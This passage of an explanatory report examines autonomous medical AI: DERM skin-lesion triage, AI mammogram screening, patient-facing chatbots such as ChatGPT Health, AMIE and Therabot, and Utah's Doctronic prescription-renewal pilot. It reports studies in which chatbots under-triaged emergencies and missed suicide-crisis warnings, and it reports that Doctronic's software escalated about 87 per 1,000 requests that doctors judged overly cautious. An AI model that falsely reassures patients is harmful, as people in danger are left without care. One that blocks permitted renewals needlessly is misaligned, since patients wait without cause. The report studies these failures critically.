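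In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, approved DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) requires trusts, which run NHS hospitals, to monitor DERM's performance. It also requires a health professional to check DERM's results for people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent. It advises new sites to consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician checks DERM's decisions, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in their procedures.

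An earlier NICE draft recommended more research instead of routine use, and warned that DERM could misdiagnose 1 in 20 melanomas and wrongly discharge the patients. A panel then found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions, which weighs potential benefits against risks that the NHS can manage while it collects data.

In March 2026 NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* began asking for data on DERM both with and without a second read. But it also downgraded the comparison between DERM and remote dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence. This is surprising, because neither main comparative study had tested whether the two were equally accurate.

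The NHS is now expanding autonomous use. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported in October that all 18 trusts in the region would start using DERM that autumn, extending it to another 9 million people. Skin Analytics says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients, finds about 98% of skin cancers and rules out cancer correctly 99.5% of the time.

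The 99.5% figure is high largely because most referred patients don't have cancer. NICE's *Committee discussion* puts the share who do at 6%, so discharging patients at random would be right 94% of the time. Among 10,000 lesions, 600 would be cancers. At the 97% sensitivity that NICE cites from earlier company data, DERM would miss 18 of them. At the 42% specificity that the company assumes in its economic model, DERM would discharge 3,948 benign lesions along with those 18 cancers. About one in 220 discharged lesions would therefore be a cancer, even with 99.5% of discharges correct.

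In an independent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a trust in north-west England, where a dermatologist checked every discharge it proposed. Reviewers examined 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis and sent 80 of the patients for an appointment. Four of them had cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that removing human review may be premature.

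Four missed cancers in 311 cases is a higher rate than expected from the company's figures, but the numbers are too small to show that DERM did worse than claimed. More cancers may also have been missed, because the reviewers discharged the other 231 patients without a biopsy.

These four cases have to be weighed against the cost of review. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second read would raise it to about 98%, which implies that the second read catches 60% of the cancers DERM misses. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the second read would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatology appointments and £60,000. About a quarter of lesions are ineligible for DERM, so the second read would catch 13 or 14 cancers among the remaining 7,500, and each would take roughly 65 appointments and £4,400. That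 seems cheap for a melanoma but is harder to justify for a small basal cell carcinoma.

DERM may be better suited to discharging patients than to advising dermatologists. Among 318 biopsied lesions, it gave the exact diagnosis in 28.6%, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. An inexact diagnosis matters little if the only question is whether a lesion is benign, but a wrong label could mislead a dermatologist. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign" to reduce automation bias.

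Skin Analytics' earlier monitoring shows how hard it is to find errors after discharge. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reported a "service sensitivity" of 100% to date, meaning that no lesion DERM discharged had come back as a cancer. But this measure counts an error only if the patient returns and gets a diagnosis during the study, so it can miss slow-growing cancers and those in patients who go elsewhere.

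### Breast screening

Most organised European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the two usually discuss any disagreement. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, distinguishes two quite different ways AI can take over part of this work.

In the more common design, AI replaces one of the two radiologists. The other still reads every mammogram, and a human specialist settles disagreements, so AI alone never clears anyone. Some studies drop the specialist and recall a woman for more tests if either reader finds something suspicious. The AI can then cause a false alarm by itself, but it still can't clear a mammogram unless the radiologist does too.

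In the other design, AI clears the lowest-risk mammograms and no radiologist reads them. In the studies in the review, AI cleared between 20% and 70% of mammograms. This design is attractive because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

The evidence from live use mostly concerns AI working alongside radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, which added AI as an independent reader in the screening of about 55,000 women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 12 German sites that used AI between 2021 and 2023, with two radiologists still reading each woman's images. Neither study can show how AI performs when no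 clinician reviews the images.

The case for letting AI clear mammograms alone relies more on simulation. Researchers run the AI on stored mammograms and count how many known cancers it would have cleared. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI clears 5,000 mammograms, including those of two women with cancer. That is one error per 2,500 cleared mammograms, so rare that a live trial would need many tens of thousands of women to distinguish two missed cancers per 10,000 women from four. Researchers would also have to wait for the missed cancers to cause symptoms or be found at the next screening.

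A simulation also has to assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did before. In this example, the share of those mammograms with cancer would roughly double, from 0.6% to 1.2%. Radiologists might become more alert because cancer is more common, or might recall more healthy women, and a simulation on stored images can't show which.

### Why these tasks suited autonomy

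Jia and colleagues argue that delegating decisions to AI requires an exact definition of the input, the output and the patient group. LumineticsCore and DERM fit this description well because each takes a specified kind of photograph and returns one of a short list of answers. DERM's algorithm also doesn't update itself, so results from testing still apply to the version in use.

ChestLink's task is broad, because to call an X-ray normal, the software has to exclude everything that might be wrong. The studies in Vasilev's review covered between 9 and 75 kinds of abnormality. ChestLink manages this because it is permitted to report only the clearest cases, which leaves most normal X-rays to radiologists.

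Researchers can also check these tools against a fairly objective standard, such as a biopsy or more detailed imaging. The standard is weaker for negative results, because doctors rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless. In one of the main DERM studies, a single dermatologist judged whether the lesions without a biopsy were benign.

Each tool has a safe default, which is to refer doubtful cases to a specialist. At a specificity of 42%, DERM would send more than half of benign lesions to a dermatologist, which wastes some appointments but does little medical harm. The default depends on having specialists available. If a rural clinic refers every unreadable retinal photograph to an eye doctor three hours away, a diagnosis may still be missed after the referral.

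### Where the results stop applying

Image quality varies far more in clinics than in trials. LumineticsCore could grade 96.1% of cases in its pivotal trial and all cases in ACCESS, but 35% of images were ungradable in the study by Dow and colleagues. Two other eye tools in Leigh's review had ungradable rates of 29.4% and 58.3%. In north-west England, DERM could not analyse the images of 208 of the 1,230 lesions. A tool's published sensitivity usually excludes such cases, so a clinic that takes poor photographs may get much less benefit than that figure suggests.

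Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that a new version, DERM Zero, was certified to assess skin cancer autonomously using a standard smartphone. Results from trained staff using a dermoscope would not show how well it works on photographs that patients take at home.

Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients. In one of the main DERM studies, no participants had black skin, and in another only 1% did. Skin Analytics' later data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to settle the question. The company can automatically send these patients to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, which it says affects 2% to 4% of patients. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because the company also reports that health professionals are less accurate on darker skin.

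The amount of work a tool saves also depends on the patients. The tool in the Danish study could have handled 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays but only 7.8% of X-rays overall, so a hospital with sicker patients should expect to save less time.

An autonomous tool can also miss conditions it was never built to find. LumineticsCore reports on diabetic eye disease and image quality, while the tool in the Rwandan trial also flagged abnormalities of the central retina and a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient with healthy blood vessels and early glaucoma could get a correct negative result from LumineticsCore and still lose sight. DERM doesn't diagnose inflammatory skin conditions, so patients who have one may move to the non-urgent queue, when a dermatologist might have treated them at the first appointment.

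A photograph of one mole also can't reveal a melanoma elsewhere on the body. Clinical experts told NICE that a face-to-face appointment allows a full skin check, but acknowledged that dermatologists currently don't have the capacity to do these checks. Many patients would therefore be unlikely to get one even if the AI tool didn't decide alone.

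## What happens when patients use a medical chatbot with no clinician behind it?

DERM and LumineticsCore work from photographs that trained staff take to a fixed standard, whereas a medical chatbot works from whatever the patient chooses to type. The patient is also the only person checking the answer, and can act on it straight away.

When patients use a chatbot with no clinician behind it, two of the three numbers in the earlier formula for errors that get past review, N × e × (1 − c), get worse. The error rate e rises because patients leave out details that matter. The catch rate c falls because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

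*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes two people who sent very similar messages to an LLM while acting out a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. The LLM correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor reviewing the replies would probably have stopped the second one, but the person who received it had nothing to compare it with.

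### The Oxford study

Those conversations come from a randomised study led by the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

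| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLMs alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | About 47% | No significant difference from LLM users |

The 47% is an estimate from the published odds ratio. People without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Using a chatbot didn't make people better at choosing where to go for care, and it made them worse at working out what might be wrong.

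Participants left out information the models needed, and their final answers often left out relevant conditions the models had named. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they did so about 69% of the time, and participants included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time. The models did worse in conversation largely because they had incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

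The second drop was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones. This is about as direct a measurement as exists of how well patients review a chatbot's suggestions. Two participants explained their choice in ways that suggested they saw the model as human-like. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

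Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them would do better. More medical knowledge could improve diagnosis by only a few percentage points, because these models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the facts. Users could gain far more from a model that asked better questions and gave clearer answers. Knowledge was a bigger limit on judging how urgently patients needed care, which the models alone got wrong 44% of the time.

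The participants were also healthy people reading a script. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to type much.

Developers often test chatbots on simulated patients, and the study casts doubt on that method too. When the researchers replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their performance on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people. A developer relying on such tests could therefore miss the scenarios where users are most likely to go wrong.

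### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing how well it could triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care. **Under-triage** means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and **over-triage** means advising more urgent care than the patient needs.

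*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. Three doctors had used clinical guidelines to set the right level of care. The underlying model was gpt-5-mini thinking, according to the paper's supplement. The table covers the 30 cases with a single right answer.

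| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

News coverage focused on the 51.6% under-triage rate, which is based on only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. In one, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In a separate analysis of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, all 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct. The under-triage rate across both sets is 17%, so the headline figure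 depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The failures are still worrying, because many real emergencies begin with symptoms that don't yet look dramatic.

Over-triage was more common but less dangerous. ChatGPT Health told most over-triaged patients to book an appointment when they could have stayed at home, and it sent none to an emergency department. It over-triaged 95.3% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home when test results were left out, and 34.4% when they were included.

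But normal test results could also be falsely reassuring. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases. For one 27-year-old patient, it appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that also included normal blood tests, although the risk was the same. Qué!'s *ChatGPT se adentra en el mundo de la salud* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT Health can connect to a user's medical records. The problem may matter more now, because users who connect their records may supply reassuring results without thinking about it.

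Comments from friends or family had a smaller effect. When someone played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of the changed advice was still acceptable.

### The dispute over the test

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Unlike people at home, the researchers had told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

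In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and other researchers in Australia tested whether the rules mattered. They gave the same 60 cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the four case descriptions behind the 51.6% figure.

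| Wording of the case | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The under-triage rate was three times as high in some formats as in others, so no single figure describes how safe these models are. In the last row, every answer scored as under-triage had advised the patient to be seen the same day. The LLMs judging the answers had to assign that advice to one of the four levels, and chose "within 24–48 hours". The doctor who audited a sample of the answers also disputed the original study's premise that the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department.

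This supports OpenAI's complaint about the 51.6% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safer in ordinary use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. On these emergencies, the more natural formats also produced more under-triage. The researchers had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

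The patient's next step matters more than the letter grade. About 60% of the free-text answers were conditional, such as advice to go to the emergency department if blood glucose was above a certain level. A doctor might give the same advice, and in a real conversation the patient could report back. But to follow it, the patient has to own a glucose meter, use it correctly and remember the threshold. The Oxford participants often left even the name of a condition mentioned in the conversation out of their answers, so it is unwise to assume they would follow a plan with several steps. Neither triage study involved patients, so neither can show how many would follow such a plan.

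Later models still make some of these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are well below the earlier 51.6%, but the cases and scoring were different, so the gap doesn't show how much the models have improved. ChatGPT Health still needs retesting, and the team plans to evaluate updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

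### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE on real patients, with a doctor watching every conversation. The study ran at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers and invited corrections. Unlike the guardrailed g-AMIE described earlier, it then told patients the possible diagnoses. Their own doctor received the transcript before the visit.

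Seven internal medicine doctors took turns supervising. They watched each chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards they spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. They never stopped a chat, but they spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

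None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but 100 is too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 with no stops would still happen about one time in twenty. Two of the three remarks concerned possible emergencies, and a patient alone at home would not have had that help.

Patients generally rated the conversations well, and their attitudes to AI became more positive. They were less sure about confidentiality and about whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy. Doctors completed 60 surveys about the visits, and in 16 they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time, thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did 57% of the time, and called it "somewhat harmful" once.

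The 56% score above counts only AMIE's first suggestion. Its full list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Reviewers who weren't told which was which rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinic doctors' about equally and found no significant difference in the safety of their treatment plans, but they preferred the doctors' plans for practicality and cost. However, the doctors had usually seen AMIE's list, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients in the analysis, so AMIE may have influenced the final diagnoses it was scored against. AMIE also couldn't examine patients, which may have lowered its score.

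The contrast with the Oxford results suggests that a chatbot can miss much less of the patient's information if it asks good questions. The study can't show whether patients would have acted sensibly on AMIE's answers, because they all already had an appointment.

The patients were also easier to handle safely than the general public. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Even so, two people had to leave during the chat because their real concern fell under those exclusions. A public chatbot gets all of these people, including some who don't mention their main problem at first. After the study appeared in The Lancet, Hits Radio reported on it under the headline *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, where "safely" applies to a chatbot with a doctor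 watching.

### Therabot and the missing supervisor

Therabot, a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College, is often cited as evidence that AI therapy works. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the Therabot trial the first of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list.

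Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). ScienceBlog reports that participants used it for an average of six hours, about as long as eight therapy sessions, and often started conversations late at night. Nearly 75% were receiving no other treatment.

MedPath reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, personally monitored all the chatbot's messages for problematic responses. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff contacted patients after inappropriate responses or immediate safety concerns. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with staff ready to step in, and it can't show what would have happened to the participants if nobody had been reading the messages.

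Monitoring may matter little for someone with mild anxiety who wants to practise a breathing exercise. It matters most for the few people who become suicidal, and an average improvement in symptoms can hide serious harm to one of them. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner did not appear in 10 of 14 written cases, so an automatic warning can't yet be assumed to do a supervisor's job.

This level of monitoring is also hard to copy in a larger product. The 106 people who used Therabot spent about 640 hours with it, or about six hours each. At that rate, a million users would generate six million hours of conversation. A company could review a small sample, but it would seldom catch a crisis in time.

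Therabot also differs from the general-purpose LLMs that most people use when they seek mental health support from a chatbot. Dartmouth's researchers designed it around established therapeutic techniques. When asked whether the trial validated the commercial apps, Jacobson said "Quite the opposite", adding that most don't appear to train their models on evidence-based practice. His colleague Michael Heinz said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

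### The case for access

The best argument for unsupervised chatbots is that many users have no supervised alternative. More than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Some use it to diagnose themselves or manage an illness because they can't easily see a doctor. Digital Health Insights reports that about 70% of health conversations take place outside clinic hours. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real", and he proposes testing and guardrails to address their failures.

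Much of this use is also low-risk. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians, mentions summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. A mistake in a list of questions will probably become apparent at the appointment.

The argument is weaker when the chatbot tells people to see a doctor, because those who can't get an appointment gain little from that advice. They benefit most from a chatbot that can reliably say when it is safe to stay at home. ChatGPT Health did worst at this, with 35.2% of responses correct. Thomas Schenk, chief medical officer at the care management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that chatbots should "err on the side of caution". That would protect some patients but make the tools less useful to people who can't see a doctor.

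The relevant comparison for a chatbot is what the person would have done without it, though critics often compare it with perfect advice. Suppose 20 people have an emergency and no doctor to ask. Ten go to hospital on a chatbot's advice, and it misses the other 10. If only 8 would have gone without it, the chatbot has helped two people. If 14 would have gone because they were worried, it has falsely reassured four. The under-triage rate is 50% in both cases, so the rate alone can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed.

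Existing evidence only partly answers this question. The Oxford study compared LLMs with people's usual methods and found no benefit, but its participants weren't ill and its models are out of date. The Therabot trial compared a chatbot with waiting, which is the right comparison for people without a therapist, but it included staff monitoring. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care people actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. Users were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. These outcomes are closer to what matters, but a change after using a tool doesn't by itself show that the tool caused it, and a symptom checker may behave differently from a general-purpose chatbot.

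A randomised trial among people with new symptoms and poor access to a clinician could settle the question. Half would get a chatbot with no clinician behind it, and the other half would do whatever they normally do, including searching the internet. Some of the second group would use chatbots anyway, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller, so researchers would need to record what everyone used. They would compare how quickly people with emergencies got treatment, how many others made unnecessary visits, and how everyone's health turned out. Researchers should report results separately for people who have a doctor, because a chatbot could help one group and harm the other.

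The trial would have to be large. If delays in getting care seriously harm 2 in 1,000 people who use their normal methods, and a chatbot halves that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding 47,000 users would be easy, since 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day. Following them up would be much harder, especially those who rarely see a doctor and so have few medical records.

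## What has Utah's trial of AI prescribing shown so far?

An AI system that prescribes does more than a chatbot that advises, because a pharmacy acts on its decision. Utah set up its pilots to find out whether such a system can eventually work without a doctor approving each case. So far, they have shown that Doctronic's own doctors usually agree with its software, but not how patients do when no doctor checks its decisions first. Doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal in July 2026, and there seems to be no public sign that any pilot had passed that stage by early December.

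### A promise not to enforce certain rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it grant "regulatory mitigation", a temporary relaxation of particular rules for a company testing an AI product. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant it. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

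The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's mitigation agreement with Doctronic is narrower than a licence. Under it, the Division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its software renews prescriptions by the agreed procedure. The Division also relaxes some telehealth rules, including one that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Privacy law still applies in full, and injured patients can still sue. A state can't waive federal law on medical devices.

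Doctronic's agreement with Utah runs for 12 months from late October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Either side can end it at any time. The software launched in January 2026, more than two months into the term.

### What Doctronic's software may renew

A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with generative AI and can complain to the state. An outside service then verifies her identity.
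2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name to hers and searches Surescripts for a newer prescription.
3. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any lab tests the drug calls for.
4. It renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the request to a doctor if her answers conflict, the case is complex or the drug may be causing problems.

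The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point, and patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they have to see a clinician. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* lists the charge as $4 per renewal.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists 190 drugs:

| Category | Drugs | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Heart and blood pressure | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin |
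| Pain and inflammation | 26 | Ibuprofen, prednisone |
| Digestive health | 19 | Omeprazole |
| Mental health, including dementia | 17 | Sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | Contraceptive pills, estradiol |
| Vitamins and supplements | 14 | Folic acid |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Allergy | 11 | Cetirizine |
| Respiratory | 10 | Albuterol |
| Eye health | 8 | Latanoprost |
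| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |
| Skin and oral health | 4 | Clobetasol |

The list excludes controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injectables. A few of the remaining drugs are vitamins that anyone can buy, but others, such as blood thinners, can cause serious harm if a patient's health has changed.

In the first review phase, doctors approve renewals in advance. The signed agreement requires this for 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. Patients will tend to ask for the most common drugs, so the phase could end before the software has renewed some of the others. Some public accounts differ from the agreement. Dinsmore, a law firm, describes advance review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much stricter requirement.

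The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't specify what results are required before the next phase can begin.

### The five-month results

Doctronic had little direct evidence on prescription renewals before it launched. Its proposal to the state cites the company's own study of 500 telehealth urgent care visits, which involved diagnosing and treating new complaints rather than deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%.

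In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second doctor found 97% appropriate. Doctors considered 69% of the escalations justified and the rest overly cautious. The table shows these percentages as numbers of cases.

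| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---:|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **Software escalated** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with escalation | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the results probably cover about 250 patients or fewer. The number of requests could be higher because some patients renewed several drugs and the state can extend the phase. If there were 250 requests, the software would have recommended about 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor endorsed. Allowing for chance in a sample that size, the true rate of appropriate renewals could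 be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

The 97% figure also comes from a lenient test. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If every renewal had to satisfy two doctors, the rate could be no higher than 91%. The first doctors' questions weren't purely random. If they had been, second doctors with the same habits would have approved about 91% of the questioned renewals, but they approved about two thirds (43 of 65).

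The choice of test also affects estimates of the software's sensitivity. Suppose that all 193 justified escalations were unsafe to renew, along with the 22 renewals that neither doctor endorsed. The software then caught 193 of 215 unsafe requests, or 90%. But if the first doctor was right to question all 65 renewals, it caught 193 of 258, or 75%. These estimates are rough, because a doctor who wants a recent lab result may not think the renewal is dangerous.

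The reviewers were Doctronic's doctors, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. The state has started an independent review, which should help. But even independent doctors would miss some problems if they saw only the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention her kidney disease, the software and both doctors could agree on an unsafe renewal. Automation bias could also lead doctors to agree with the software too often.

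Most importantly, a doctor reviewed every patient's case in these results. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. These findings are mildly reassuring, but doctors could have stopped any unsafe renewal, and harm from a missed blood test might take months to appear. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the state judged that existing safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

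The benefits were also unproven. When the Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), it promised to track whether patients took their medicines more reliably, how satisfied they were and what the service cost. Three months in, the state had only anecdotes about convenience, such as help in several languages and at any hour, and had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

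Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it escalates too cautiously. That could help the 87 patients per 1,000 who waited for a doctor unnecessarily, but the software might also approve some of the 193 requests it was right to escalate. The 91% agreement rate also wouldn't apply to the new version. The state said it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

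### The fight over suspension

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot immediately "pending further discussion". The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. It also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the programme's oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors.

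The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. It said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, and the two later set up a joint working group.

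The state had the better argument about suspending the pilot in April, because doing so would have stopped a service in which doctors approved every renewal and ended the collection of data the board would need to judge it. But the state's reply didn't address the board's main worry about what would happen once doctors stopped approving renewals in advance. Physician review in the first phase can't show that the third phase will be safe. The board's complaint about consultation was also reasonable, whatever the merits of the software.

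In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, took a more conditional position, urging the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish this, and that evaluators should also check whether the software misses important problems or works less well for some groups of patients. The College's criticism of the data is sound, even though doctors have a professional interest in keeping control of prescribing.

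According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a March 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups. A patient whose lisinopril renewals are all appropriate could still miss a visit at which a doctor would have noticed another problem. Comparing the software's decisions with a doctor's can't detect this harm, because each decision may be correct.

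None of these results include a comparison with ordinary care. Busy doctors handling refill requests also make mistakes, but nobody in the dispute has produced an error rate for them. The state could ask independent doctors to review a mix of Doctronic and ordinary renewals without telling them which were which. If they questioned 9% of each, the software would look much better than the 9% figure suggests on its own.

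### Should the software need medical records?

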